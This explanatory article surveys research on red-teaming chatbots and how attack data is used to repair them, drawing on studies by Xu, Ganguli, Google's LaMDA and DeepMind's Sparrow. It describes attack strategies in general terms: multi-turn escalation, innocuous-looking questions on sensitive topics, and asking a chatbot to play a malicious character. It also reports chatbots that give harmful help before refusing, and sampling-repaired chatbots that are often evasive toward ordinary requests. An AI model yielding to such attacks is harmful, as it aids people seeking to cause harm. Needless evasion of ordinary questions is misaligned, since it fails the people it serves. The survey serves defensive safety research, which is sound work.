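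The test may exaggerate the improvement from 87.2% to 94.4%. Its 180 conversations came in equal numbers from attacks on six chatbots, including the system that scored 87.2%, so that system was tested on 30 conversations in which workers had been looking for its weaknesses. None of the conversations came from attacks on the system that scored 94.4%, because the researchers trained its classifier after the attacks were over.

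The retrained chatbot did much worse than the best filter, but that comparison is unfair because its training made no use of the new attacks. The researchers also tested the same classifiers both as filters and as a way to select examples for retraining. With the better classifier, 87.2% of replies were acceptable when it was used as a filter and 75.6% when it was used for retraining. With a variant also trained on automatically labelled conversations, the figures were 83.9% and 78.3%. Filtering did better both times, probably because a filter checks the reply the chatbot has drafted, whereas a retrained chatbot has only its training to rely on.

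On the Wikipedia comments, the order was reversed. The retrained chatbot gave acceptable replies 99.4% of the time, and two other retrained versions reached 100%. All the filters scored about 98%, with or without the new attack data. These openly abusive comments were similar to the classifiers' original training data, which included other comments from the same collection. This test would have made the retrained chatbot look like the safest system, although nearly a quarter of its replies to deliberate attacks were unacceptable.

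### The effect on ordinary conversation

No system in the table was significantly more or less engaging than the unprotected chatbot. Changing the subject seems to have helped. When the researchers trained a chatbot to give a bland apology instead, only 40% of raters preferred it to the unprotected version, a significant loss.

The topic filter flags politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, whether or not anyone is being offensive. It catches different things from a safety classifier, which flagged only 9.6% of messages in a set of conversations about such topics. Used alone, the topic filter raised the share of acceptable replies to attacks from 55.0% to 73.3%, but only 37% of raters preferred the result to the unprotected chatbot. Adding it to the best safety classifier prevented about four more unsafe replies out of 180 but raised interruptions in ordinary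 chat from 0.3% to 4.8%, and the researchers preferred to deploy the safety classifier alone.

The 0.3% figure means that the new classifier hardly ever interrupted a friendly conversation. The attack data does not explain this, because the variant with automatically labelled conversations had the same rate and was not trained on the new attacks. The rates are also rough, because people talked to each system separately and the results partly reflect what they happened to discuss. For example, the topic filter alone changed the subject in 8.0% of replies, while the topic filter and safety classifier together did so in 4.8%, even though a second filter can only add interruptions to the same conversation. Small talk is also an easy test for false alarms, since few remarks in it are close to offensive.

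### What made the new data useful

Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial nature of the new data mattered most. They based this on three classifiers of the same size, tested on single messages from earlier studies and on 191 of the new conversations. The table gives F1 for the unsafe class.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | 2019 attacks | New attacks on chatbots |
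|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets only | 84.8% | 95.1% | 85.9% | 60.7% |
| New attacks added, one message at a time | 83.3% | 93.5% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| New attacks added, with the conversation | 83.3% | 93.6% | 83.9% | 80.8% |

The researchers considered two differences between the new data and the old. The new data came from attacks, and it contained whole conversations. Removing the earlier messages lowered the score by only 2.5 points, from 80.8% to 78.3%. Classifiers without the new data scored about 61%, so most of the gain remained without the earlier messages. The researchers attributed the remaining gain to the attacks.

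The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the classifier that scored 60.7% had also trained on attack data, including messages that people had written to fool the 2019 classifiers. It lacked data from this exercise, with its chatbot-written replies, its topics and its way of labelling. The test conversations shared these features with the new training data, and some of the same workers may have written both. The researchers noted that the new classifier had an advantage because its training data most closely resembled the test.

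Adding the new data lowered the classifier's F1 on the 2019 attacks from 85.9% to 83.9%, although it should have helped there too if attack data taught a classifier to resist attacks in general. The study also had no comparison set, which a fair test of the researchers' explanation would need. In such a set, similar workers would talk to the same chatbots without trying to provoke them, and checkers would label the replies in the same way.

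Another study provides a little evidence that the classifier trained on the chatbot attacks also works on other data. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested existing classifiers on replies that are harmless on their own but unsafe as answers, such as agreement with a hateful remark. The classifier trained on the chatbot attacks had an average F1 score of 66.5% across safe and unsafe replies, compared with 59.3% for a classifier from the 2019 study and 50.8% for random guessing. A classifier that they trained on their own examples scored 85.7%, but it had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, as did the one in Xu and colleagues' test.

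The new attacks therefore helped somewhat with a different kind of unsafe reply, but far less than on their own test, where the gain was 20 points. Sun and colleagues suspected that such classifiers neglect the earlier messages in a conversation because so many unsafe replies in their training data are recognisable without them. That would also explain why Xu and colleagues lost so little by removing those messages. Their result shows that context added little in this dataset, but it may matter much more in others.

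### Why a replay is weaker than a new attack

Nobody attacked the system in live conversation once it had the new classifier. Its 94.4% result comes entirely from stored conversations, in which it wrote only the last reply. The study covers one attack and one repair, but not a second round of attacks, which would show how people respond to the repaired system.

In a replay, another chatbot has written all the earlier replies. This can make the test too harsh, because the new system might have changed the subject several turns before and avoided the situation. A replay can also be too easy. A live attacker who sees a sudden change of subject can tell that something triggered it and can reword the message or try another approach, while a stored attack continues unchanged.

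A live attacker also gets more than one reply. If 5.6% of the new system's replies to attacks are unacceptable and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable reply in a seven-reply conversation is 1 − 0.944⁷, or about 33%. Independence is a crude but reasonable assumption. About 24% of replies in the conversations that the researchers collected were unsafe, so if replies were independent, 85% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. The actual share was 79%. An attacker who learned from each reply could succeed against the new system in more than 33% of conversations.

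The published failures suggest where such an attacker might start. In both examples, the user asked an ordinary-looking question without offensive words. One question was about hypothetical violence, and the other invited the chatbot to express dislike of a nation. The new classifier passed both questions and the chatbot's unsuitable answers. An attacker who found this weakness would probably keep asking similar questions, but the stored test records it as two isolated failures.

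The earlier systems have live results because workers attacked them during data collection. The unprotected chatbot gave unsafe replies 29.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% with the 2019 classifier, 9.9% with the better classifier, and 19.3% for the retrained chatbot. Filters and retraining therefore seem to have made attacks harder for people who could adapt, which the replay cannot show.

Xu and colleagues warned against using these rates to compare systems, because the attackers differed. For example, in the 2020 version, a chatbot trained to use fewer gendered words gave unsafe replies 40.1% of the time in live attacks, over 10 percentage points more than the unprotected chatbot, but the two had almost equal rates on the stored conversations. The live attackers may have found a real weakness, or they may simply have been more skilled than those who attacked the unprotected chatbot.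 Assigning workers to chatbots at random, over the same period, would help separate these explanations.

Xu and colleagues' best result on the stored attacks was a failure rate of 3.4%. They asked whether that rate would be acceptable for a chatbot in public use but left the question open, and they did not claim that their systems were safe.

### Later uses of the conversations

Researchers have long used the dataset for training and testing. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023), for example, used it in experiments with safety classifiers, cutting each conversation to the last two or four messages. Other researchers used it to test whether the attacks worked on different chatbots and to find out how best to retrain chatbots on the attacks.

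Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, sent 38,472 of the human messages to three chatbots and collected ten replies to each message from each chatbot. For about 37% of the messages, at least half of each chatbot's replies were unsafe. Many attacks therefore exploited weaknesses that the chatbots shared, so data from attacks on one chatbot may help to protect another. Attackers can also practise on one chatbot and then try what they have learned on others.

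They then trained a model to read an existing reply and write a message that could have prompted it, which turned 14,302 effective messages into 122,692. To repair the chatbot DialoGPT, they paired provocative messages with changes of subject, as Xu and colleagues had done, and mixed in ordinary conversation. Half of their test messages had usually drawn unsafe replies and half had not. Before retraining, 47.5% of DialoGPT's replies to these messages were unsafe. Retraining reduced this to 17.4% when the training messages usually worked as attacks and to 20.7% when they usually failed.

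The advantage came from the harder half of the test, where the unsafe rates after training were 21.3% and 28.2%. On the easier half, the two kinds of training data did about equally well. This gives some support to collecting successful attacks for retraining. However, Zhang and colleagues relied on automatic judges, one of which had been trained on the original attack conversations. In a check of 100 replies, the judges were right 86% of the time. The test also counted only unsafe replies, so a chatbot that always changed the subject would have done extremely well.

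How much the conversations improve a chatbot's safety depends on how a developer uses them. In *Learn What NOT to Learn*, Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of Facebook's chatbot on the same dataset in several ways and measured the toxicity of its replies with an automatic classifier. Training on all the conversations barely helped, lowering the toxicity score from 3.13 to 2.83. This is expected, because the data includes the unsafe messages and ordinary training teaches a chatbot to imitate whatever it is given. Training on the safe messages alone lowered the score to 1.16.

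The best result, 0.61, came from using the unsafe messages as examples of what to avoid. Khalatbari and colleagues trained one model on safe messages and another on unsafe ones, then trained the chatbot to make its predictions more like the first model's and less like the second's. This chatbot never used a stock reply, which they considered an advantage because abruptly changing the subject interrupts the conversation and can make users lose interest. They tested it on single exchanges, without new attackers who could respond to what it wrote.

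## Experiments that train the chatbot on attackers' judgements

When Xu and colleagues retrained their chatbot, they had to supply the reply it should have given to each hostile message, and they used a stock change of subject. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead showed attackers two replies at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one, so nobody had to write a model answer. The researchers let the attackers decide what "harmful" meant. They used the attackers' choices to train a second model to score replies, then used the scores to repair the chatbot.

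Showing two replies also sped up the attacks. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so each message gave the attacker two chances.

### How choices become scores

The model that learns from these choices is a preference model. It reads a conversation and a possible reply, and gives the reply a score. If reply A scores *a* and reply B scores *b*, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer A is:

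P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores, *a* − *b*. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher.

Suppose an attacker picks A as the more harmful reply, so B counts as the preferred reply. Before training, the model scores A at 0.5 and B at 0, which gives B only a 38% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to raise that probability, so A's score falls and B's rises. If the scores become −0.5 for A and 1 for B, the probability for B is 82%. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model can also score replies that no attacker has seen.

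The probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged, so no particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes unsafe. The attackers' choices don't mark that point either, since someone who sees two harmless replies, or two terrible ones, still has to pick one. But the choices contain information that a safe-or-unsafe label would miss. If two replies are both unsafe, but one is a rude remark and the other gives dangerous advice, the attacker's choice records which is worse.

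A preference model trained only on harmful replies could give its best scores to a chatbot that refused every request. Ganguli and colleagues therefore collected a separate set of choices about which replies were more helpful, and trained the model on both sets.

### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler repair, which Ganguli and colleagues call rejection sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. For each message, the system generates 16 replies, the preference model scores them, and the system keeps the one scored least harmful. The researchers kept the best two because their attackers needed a pair to compare.

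Such sampling works badly against an attack that nearly always succeeds, because it can only choose among replies that the chatbot already writes. Suppose half of a chatbot's possible replies to an attack are harmful, the 16 replies are independent, and the preference model ranks them perfectly. The top reply would then be harmful only if all 16 were, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts. If 90% of the possible replies are harmful, it happens 18.5% of the time, and an attacker who saw the best two replies would find at least one harmful reply 51% of the time. Real preference models also make ranking mistakes, probably more often on kinds of attack that are missing from their training data.

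The other repair, reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes the chatbot itself:

1. The chatbot writes a reply to a message.
2. The preference model scores the reply.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over many conversations.

After reinforcement learning, the chatbot can run without the preference model. The extra computation happens during training, whereas sampling takes little setup but needs 16 replies and the preference model every time a user writes something. Reinforcement learning also carries its own risk, because the chatbot learns to write whatever scores well. If the preference model wrongly favours some kind of reply, the chatbot will tend to produce more of it.

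### Live attacks on twelve models

Ganguli and colleagues tested four types of chatbot, each in three sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The plain model started with one example conversation, just enough to make it reply like an assistant. The prompted model started with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The other two types added either sampling or reinforcement learning to the prompted model.

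The 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks in total:

| Type of chatbot | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Best of 16 replies | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received far more attacks than any other because those attacks supplied the training data. The researchers used the choices attackers made in them to train preference models of all three sizes, then built the repaired chatbots with those models. Crowdworkers then attacked the repaired chatbots 11,852 times. Xu and colleagues tested their best system only on stored attacks, not on new ones.

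Each attacker wrote a short plan, held an open-ended conversation, usually of one to four turns, and rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which type they were facing. This largely avoids the problem that prevented Xu and colleagues from comparing their live results. The main results held in a statistical model that allowed for each worker's ability, the harmfulness of the plan and the hiring platform.

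Random assignment could not remove every difference, because the repaired chatbots did not exist until the researchers had collected attacks on the prompted one. Some of the attacks on the prompted chatbot must therefore have come earlier, and the statistical checks did not include the date or the attacker's experience. If workers improved with practice, as Xu and colleagues' did, the repaired chatbots faced better attackers and the study understates the benefit of the repairs. The study overstates that benefit if workers grew tired of the task.

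### Which repairs worked

Across all the models, attackers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Sampling was the hardest type to attack at every size. All the training choices came from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter model, so data from attacks on one chatbot helped to protect smaller ones, at least within the same family of models.

Ganguli and colleagues put most emphasis on their finding that chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. This result depends on how the researchers measured success. They used the preference model to score every reply and recorded the lowest score in each conversation. The trend appears in these scores, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of chatbot.

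The researchers used reinforcement learning to train these chatbots to get high scores from a preference model, so good scores are partly a result of the training, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. A larger chatbot may just be better at producing what the preference model rewards. The researchers also paired each chatbot with a preference model of matching size, so the trend could come from the size of either. On the other hand, the attackers' ratings are noisy, and reviewers often disagreed with the attackers about which attacks had worked, so the ratings could have hidden a real improvement. The study gives some reason to think this kind of training works better on larger models, but it doesn't establish that people found the larger ones harder to attack successfully.

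Sampling and reinforcement learning scored equally well at 52 billion parameters, but sampling did better at the smaller sizes. Xu and colleagues had found a similar advantage for filtering over retraining. The explanation may be the same, since sampling also checks the replies that the chatbot has written.

The result for the prompted model shows most clearly how a fixed test can mislead. In earlier tests on a stored collection of prompts, Anthropic's researchers had found the 14 examples surprisingly effective at reducing toxic replies, especially in larger models. When people attacked the same kind of model in conversation, the examples gave no significant protection, and at the largest size the prompted model scored slightly worse than the plain one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the stored prompts were less hostile than a conversation with a determined person. A developer who had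 relied on the stored prompts would have released the chatbot with a safety measure that did little against attackers.

Ganguli and colleagues judged that the chatbots using sampling were often harmless because they were evasive, which qualifies the method's success. They based this on reading the replies and did not measure how often it happened. Evasive answers may be perfectly acceptable when a request is malicious, but they are a problem for people with ordinary questions. The experiment could not measure that problem because all the participants were acting as attackers.

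The attack data may not account for all of the improvement either. The preference model also learned from the choices about helpfulness, and the study did not test a version trained only on harmless conversations. It shows that the whole procedure made chatbots harder to attack, but not how much the attackers' choices contributed.

### What still got through

Neither repair made a chatbot safe, and many conversations with both types were still scored as harmful. In one published example, a chatbot using sampling began to answer a harmful request and became reluctant only as the conversation got worse. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning also gave help, with invented details, before it refused. A chatbot that refuses only after several messages may already have given the attacker some help.

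Success also varied by subject. Requests for advice on violence seemed to work better than attempts to draw out offensive language. Among the five most common categories in a sample of 1,000 attacks, those seeking unethical but non-violent behaviour, such as lying or cheating, had a relatively high success rate. Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because such attacks are subtler. Similarly, the 2019 offensive-language classifier stopped obvious abuse more easily than implied abuse.

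The researchers also attacked the models informally themselves and found successful methods, some of them fairly simple, that are missing from the crowdworkers' thousands of attacks. One was to ask the chatbot trained with reinforcement learning to play a malicious character, which exploited its willingness to help. None of the crowdworkers tried to obtain harmful computer code either, although the models had been trained partly on code.

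### Separating the attackers from the judges

Google judged replies differently when it built LaMDA, a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked people to hold conversations of five to ten exchanges. Some conversations were natural, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others the participants tried on every turn to provoke an unsafe reply. These attackers pressed a thumbs-down button when they succeeded. They stopped after five exchanges if they had an unsafe reply by then, and after ten if they still had none.

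The training labels came from three other workers rather than from the attackers' own marks. These workers checked every reply against a written list of safety objectives, which covered matters such as dangerous advice, slurs and harmful misinformation. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three cleared it on every objective. Unlike the choices in Anthropic's experiment, these labels do not record which of two unsafe replies is worse. Thoppilan and colleagues considered them too coarse to show how harmful a reply was.

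The exercise produced about 8,000 conversations and 48,348 labelled replies, of which 6,538 (13.5%) were unsafe. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these labels, so the same model could write replies and rate them. They used the predictions to repair the chatbot in two ways. When a user wrote a message, the system generated several replies, discarded any whose predicted safety was below a threshold, and chose the most sensible, specific and interesting of the rest. The researchers also used the predictions of safety and quality to select 800,000 turns from 2.5 million in earlier training conversations, and trained the model further on those.

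The table shows the percentage of replies that human judges considered safe:

| Parameters | Before the repair | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

The smallest repaired model was safer than the largest unrepaired one, so training on the labels mattered far more than size. In the 137-billion-parameter model, the share of unsafe replies fell from 12% to 4.8%. The final version had also learned to look up facts, but without that step the share was already down to 5.4%. The safety and quality training therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain.

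LaMDA's method of choosing replies rewards evasion less. It ranks the replies that pass a safety threshold by quality, so a vague answer should rank low. In ordinary conversation, the share of the largest model's replies that were specific to what the user had said rose from 49.8% to 79%, and the share that judges found interesting rose from 15.8% to 25.7%. The safer chatbot was therefore not duller in general, but it could still be evasive when someone attacks it, which these scores don't measure.

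The safety scores come from a fixed test of 1,458 turns set aside from the attack conversations. Each model wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. The test shows that the repair worked on attacks the model had not trained on, but not how the model would perform against live attackers. The test and training data also came from the same collection exercise. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that most participants found common problems and missed rare ones, and a test drawn from such conversations will tend to miss the same rare problems.

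### Attacking one rule at a time

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot with a list of rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. Each attacker tried to make Sparrow break one specific rule. The researchers used the conversations to train a rule model, which predicts whether a reply breaks a rule.

In a separate task, participants saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most. These choices trained a preference model for usefulness. Reinforcement learning then used both models to reward replies that people would probably like and that did not break the rules. Participants kept talking to the retrained chatbot, naturally and as attackers, and their conversations became further training data. Sparrow's development was a full build-break-fix cycle, with reinforcement learning as the fix.

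Participants who attacked Sparrow, the trained chatbot, made it break a rule 8% of the time. The original chatbot broke rules roughly three times as often. Both results come from live attacks, so they are better evidence about hostile users than LaMDA's scores. Sparrow also remained useful by at least one measure, giving a plausible answer with supporting evidence to 78% of factual questions.

LaMDA's unsafe replies fell by 60% and Sparrow's rule-breaking by about two-thirds, but the two figures measure different things. The LaMDA figure is based on the share of its replies to stored attacks that were unsafe under Google's safety objectives. The Sparrow figure comes from live attempts to make the chatbot break DeepMind's rules, and DeepMind reports how often it did so only as a share "of the time", which could mean replies or conversations. Ganguli and colleagues compared average ratings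 and scores, so their study offers no single percentage comparable to these.

Naming a rule for each attack helps test all the rules, because an attacker who may break any of them will probably choose the easiest. It is also easier to judge whether a chatbot claimed to be human than whether it was harmful in general. But nobody is then looking for harms that the list of rules leaves out. Anthropic's attackers chose their own topics, and reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 categories often needed the one marked "Other". DeepMind called its rules preliminary and wanted experts and affected groups to help improve them.

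Like Anthropic's experiment, Sparrow's comparison measures the effect of the whole repair. The trained chatbot differed from the original in both its preference training and its rule training, so the two-thirds reduction does not show how much the attack conversations contributed.

### How laboratories describe the cycle now

By 2024, Microsoft was using a version of the cycle for its Phi family of small language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls it "break-fix". In each round, the developers prepared training data, trained the model, tested it on benchmarks and passed it to Microsoft's own team of attackers, who identified its weaknesses.

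Haider and colleagues repaired the chatbot with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate preference model. It trains the chatbot on pairs of replies, using the same logistic formula as before, but a reply's score now depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than it was before training. Training therefore repairs the chatbot directly, by raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. They found that the cycle significantly reduced harmful content in a range of situations, but advised users to consider further protections for their own applications.

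For the next model, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the same Microsoft team imitated average and hostile users, in single messages and longer conversations. The team found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further rounds of safety training. They also reported strong defences against known jailbreak techniques. The paper gives no failure rates from before and after this training that could be compared with Sparrow's.

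OpenAI tested GPT-Live, which handles speech, in three rounds, according to its system card (a published safety report). In the first, internal and external attackers tested the models in several languages before any safety training, to establish a baseline. The other two rounds followed as the developers improved the safeguards. The attackers worked without the surrounding filters, so they were testing the models' own training alone. They covered risks such as impersonation, scams and users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, along with altered audio.

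According to the system card, OpenAI used the early findings to decide which risks to concentrate on. This links attacks to repairs less directly than the 2022 experiments did, where an attacker's choice between two replies became a training example. A developer might learn from a few successful attacks that the model handles impersonation badly, then write or generate thousands of new examples on that subject without training on the attack conversations themselves. The system card's wording is compatible with both this approach and training on the attack conversations.

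OpenAI's statements about the training data for GPT-5.6, a model from 2026, are similarly general. In an August update, OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the model's training sources. That category could include attack conversations, but it is too broad to show how many there were or how the developers used them. The original system card reports that expert and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, and that OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks that took over 700,000 GPU hours (hours on specialised AI chips).

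Human attackers now share the work with programs, partly because so much testing is needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) described existing methods of attack testing as unable to keep pace with the company's models. It introduced a model trained to find weaknesses so that developers could fix them before wider release.

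## Studies of the attackers and their instructions

The results of an attack exercise depend on the attackers as well as the chatbot. Some people are much better at attacking than others, and most look for the kinds of failure described in their instructions. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who were collecting attacks for other purposes and recorded who succeeded. Many of them call these exercises red-teaming, after the military practice of having one team play the enemy.

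### What made crowdworkers more successful

Crowdworkers who try to provoke a chatbot often start by swearing at it. This produces little useful data, because existing classifiers already catch obvious abuse. Xu and colleagues therefore changed their instructions to advise workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead.

They measured the effect with logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Each factor has a coefficient, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that coefficient gives the number by which the factor multiplies the odds. The analysis also accounted for which chatbot each worker was attacking.

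| Factor | Unsafe reply, judged by later raters | Unsafe reply, judged by the attacker | Unsafe message from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 0.19 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Each further message in the conversation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Each further task by the same worker | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Each task the worker completed in total | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 (not significant) |

With the new instructions, workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and drew more unsafe replies. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 21% according to the later raters (*e*^0.19 = 1.21) but doubled according to the attackers themselves (*e*^0.70 = 2.01). If the old instructions had drawn unsafe replies 24% of the time, roughly the study's average, the new ones would raise that rate to 28% by the raters' judgments and 39% by the attackers'.

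The new instructions may therefore have changed how attackers marked replies as well as how they attacked. An attacker looking for bad answers on sensitive topics may count a clumsy opinion as bad when other readers would accept it. The raters' lower figure is safer to use, but it may also include other changes over time, since the paper describes one set of instructions replacing another, without workers being randomly assigned to the two.

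Attackers also succeeded more often as a conversation went on, with the odds of an unsafe reply growing by about 15% per message. In a 14-message conversation, the chatbot's first and last replies are 12 messages apart, so the odds grow by a factor of *e*^(0.14 × 12), or about 5.4. If the first reply had a 10% chance of being unsafe, the last would have a 37% chance.

Xu and colleagues believe that workers were learning the weaknesses of the particular chatbot they were talking to. The rise may also be partly due to the attackers' messages becoming more offensive as the conversation went on, since offensive messages drew unsafe replies far more often than inoffensive ones. In either case, a test that allows only one message per attempt will underestimate what a patient user can do.

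Practice across conversations had a smaller effect. Each completed task raised the odds by about 4%, which compounds to roughly 50% over ten tasks. Experienced workers also wrote more offensive messages, so they had not simply become subtler.

Workers who succeeded were also more likely to come back. To separate this effect from practice, Xu and colleagues looked only at each worker's first task. People who went on to do more tasks were already better at the start. Each additional task a worker eventually completed was associated with an increase of 0.1 in the log-odds of success on the first task, so someone who went on to complete eleven tasks had about 2.7 times the odds of someone who stopped after one. The new instructions still helped in this analysis, raising the odds of success by about 35%.

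Xu and colleagues welcomed this self-selection because it made data collection more efficient. It also makes chatbots tested at different times harder to compare, because weaker attackers drop out while the rest improve.

### A few people made most of the attacks

The 324 workers who attacked Anthropic's chatbots all lived in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

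About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The other 270 or so workers averaged fewer than 30. The researchers' statistical checks allowed for differences in ability between workers, so this imbalance does not undermine their comparison of the chatbots. But the collection mostly reflects the habits of those 50 people, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for attacks that nobody tried.

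Paying by the set also rewarded speed. Some workers wrote a template, such as a demand for an insulting term for a given group, and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in, which produced many attacks but tested very little. The crowdworkers earned at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 per attack, and Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold.

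Of the 115 workers who completed a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none were under 25. The researchers collected the answers anonymously, so they could not check whether people of different backgrounds found different failures.

The researchers left most choices to the attackers. They asked people to make the chatbot behave badly, suggested some topics, and told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one subject per attack. Nobody tried to obtain harmful computer code. The researchers could have listed code as a possible target, but they had wanted to encourage creativity by prescribing as little as possible. They were unsure how much to prescribe. Open instructions allow attacks the researchers didn't expect, but whole subjects can go untested because no attacker thinks of them.

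### Raters often disagree about success

To find out whether other people would agree with the attackers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues gave 1,000 conversations to reviewers. Half were attacks on the largest prompted chatbot and half on the largest one trained with reinforcement learning. Three reviewers rated each attack on the same 0-to-4 scale the attacker had used.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

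kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers grouped the ratings into success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The reviewers therefore agreed with one another somewhat better than with the attackers.

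A kappa of 0.49 still leaves a lot of disagreement. If two raters each called 35% of attacks successful, about the share the attackers reported, they would agree 54.5% of the time by chance (0.35² + 0.65²). With a kappa of 0.49, they would agree on about 77% of attacks and disagree on the other 23%.

The rule for combining votes can matter as much as the chatbot's behaviour. If three raters each have an independent 40% chance of calling a borderline reply unsafe, the reply counts as unsafe 78% of the time when one vote is enough, 35% when the rule requires a majority, and 6% when it requires all three votes. Google's majority rule for LaMDA and Xu and colleagues' rule, under which the attacker's vote could decide alone, could therefore have produced different labels for the same reply.

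Disagreement among raters can also hide real improvements. If a repair cuts the true attack success rate from 40% to 20%, but raters misjudge 15% of successful attacks and 15% of failed ones, the measured rates will be 43% and 29%. The repair then appears to have lowered the rate by 14 points instead of 20, and a small study might miss the improvement.

Adding more raters reduces random mistakes but does not help when none of them knows the answer. Some workers asked the chatbot for instructions involving weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether the workers had the expertise to judge the replies. The researchers also asked attackers how harmful and how usable each reply was, but found no clear signal in the answers. Among other things, they proposed bringing in outside organisations with the relevant knowledge.

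### Simulated attackers with different instructions

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of instructions. It reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones, and identifies thirteen ways in which the instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is about the risk, how long it is, and whether it includes examples and a definition of harm. The others are the attackers' expertise, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the attackers' role, the method of judging success, the format for reports, the limits on time and resources, whether participants work at the same time, and what they gain by taking part.

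Attack exercises can differ greatly even when they test the same chatbot for the same kind of harm. Instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words, and attackers may have half an hour or two weeks.

Feffer and colleagues then ran 22,500 simulated attacks to see which differences matter, using language models instead of people as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human attackers, including those by Xu and colleagues and by Ganguli and colleagues. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automated method refined them. The researchers sent each attack to five models with downloadable weights. Another model scored the replies, and 20,812 of the results were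 usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |

The rates are per attack. Attacks written from instructions with examples succeeded about 50% more often than those written from instructions without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a definition may trigger a model's safety training and make it refuse.

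The evidence on the effects of examples and definitions is observational, because every version of a given set of instructions kept whatever examples and definitions the original had. The comparison is therefore between five original texts, however many attacks came from each, and those texts differ in many other ways. The evidence that definitions have an effect is also statistically weak (p = 0.042 in the main test). A stronger experiment would take one text and add or remove only the examples.

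The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail in the instructions, so those results are more reliable. The effect of detail varied by kind of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it dropped from 20.7% to 16% and then rose to 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks seeking physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were broad and about 5% when they were more specific. That model seems to guard well against well-known dangers but less well against vaguer requests.

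Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model by about 1.31. An exercise may therefore find few failures because the chatbot is robust or because the instructions directed attackers to subjects it handles well. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the full text would help people cause harm.

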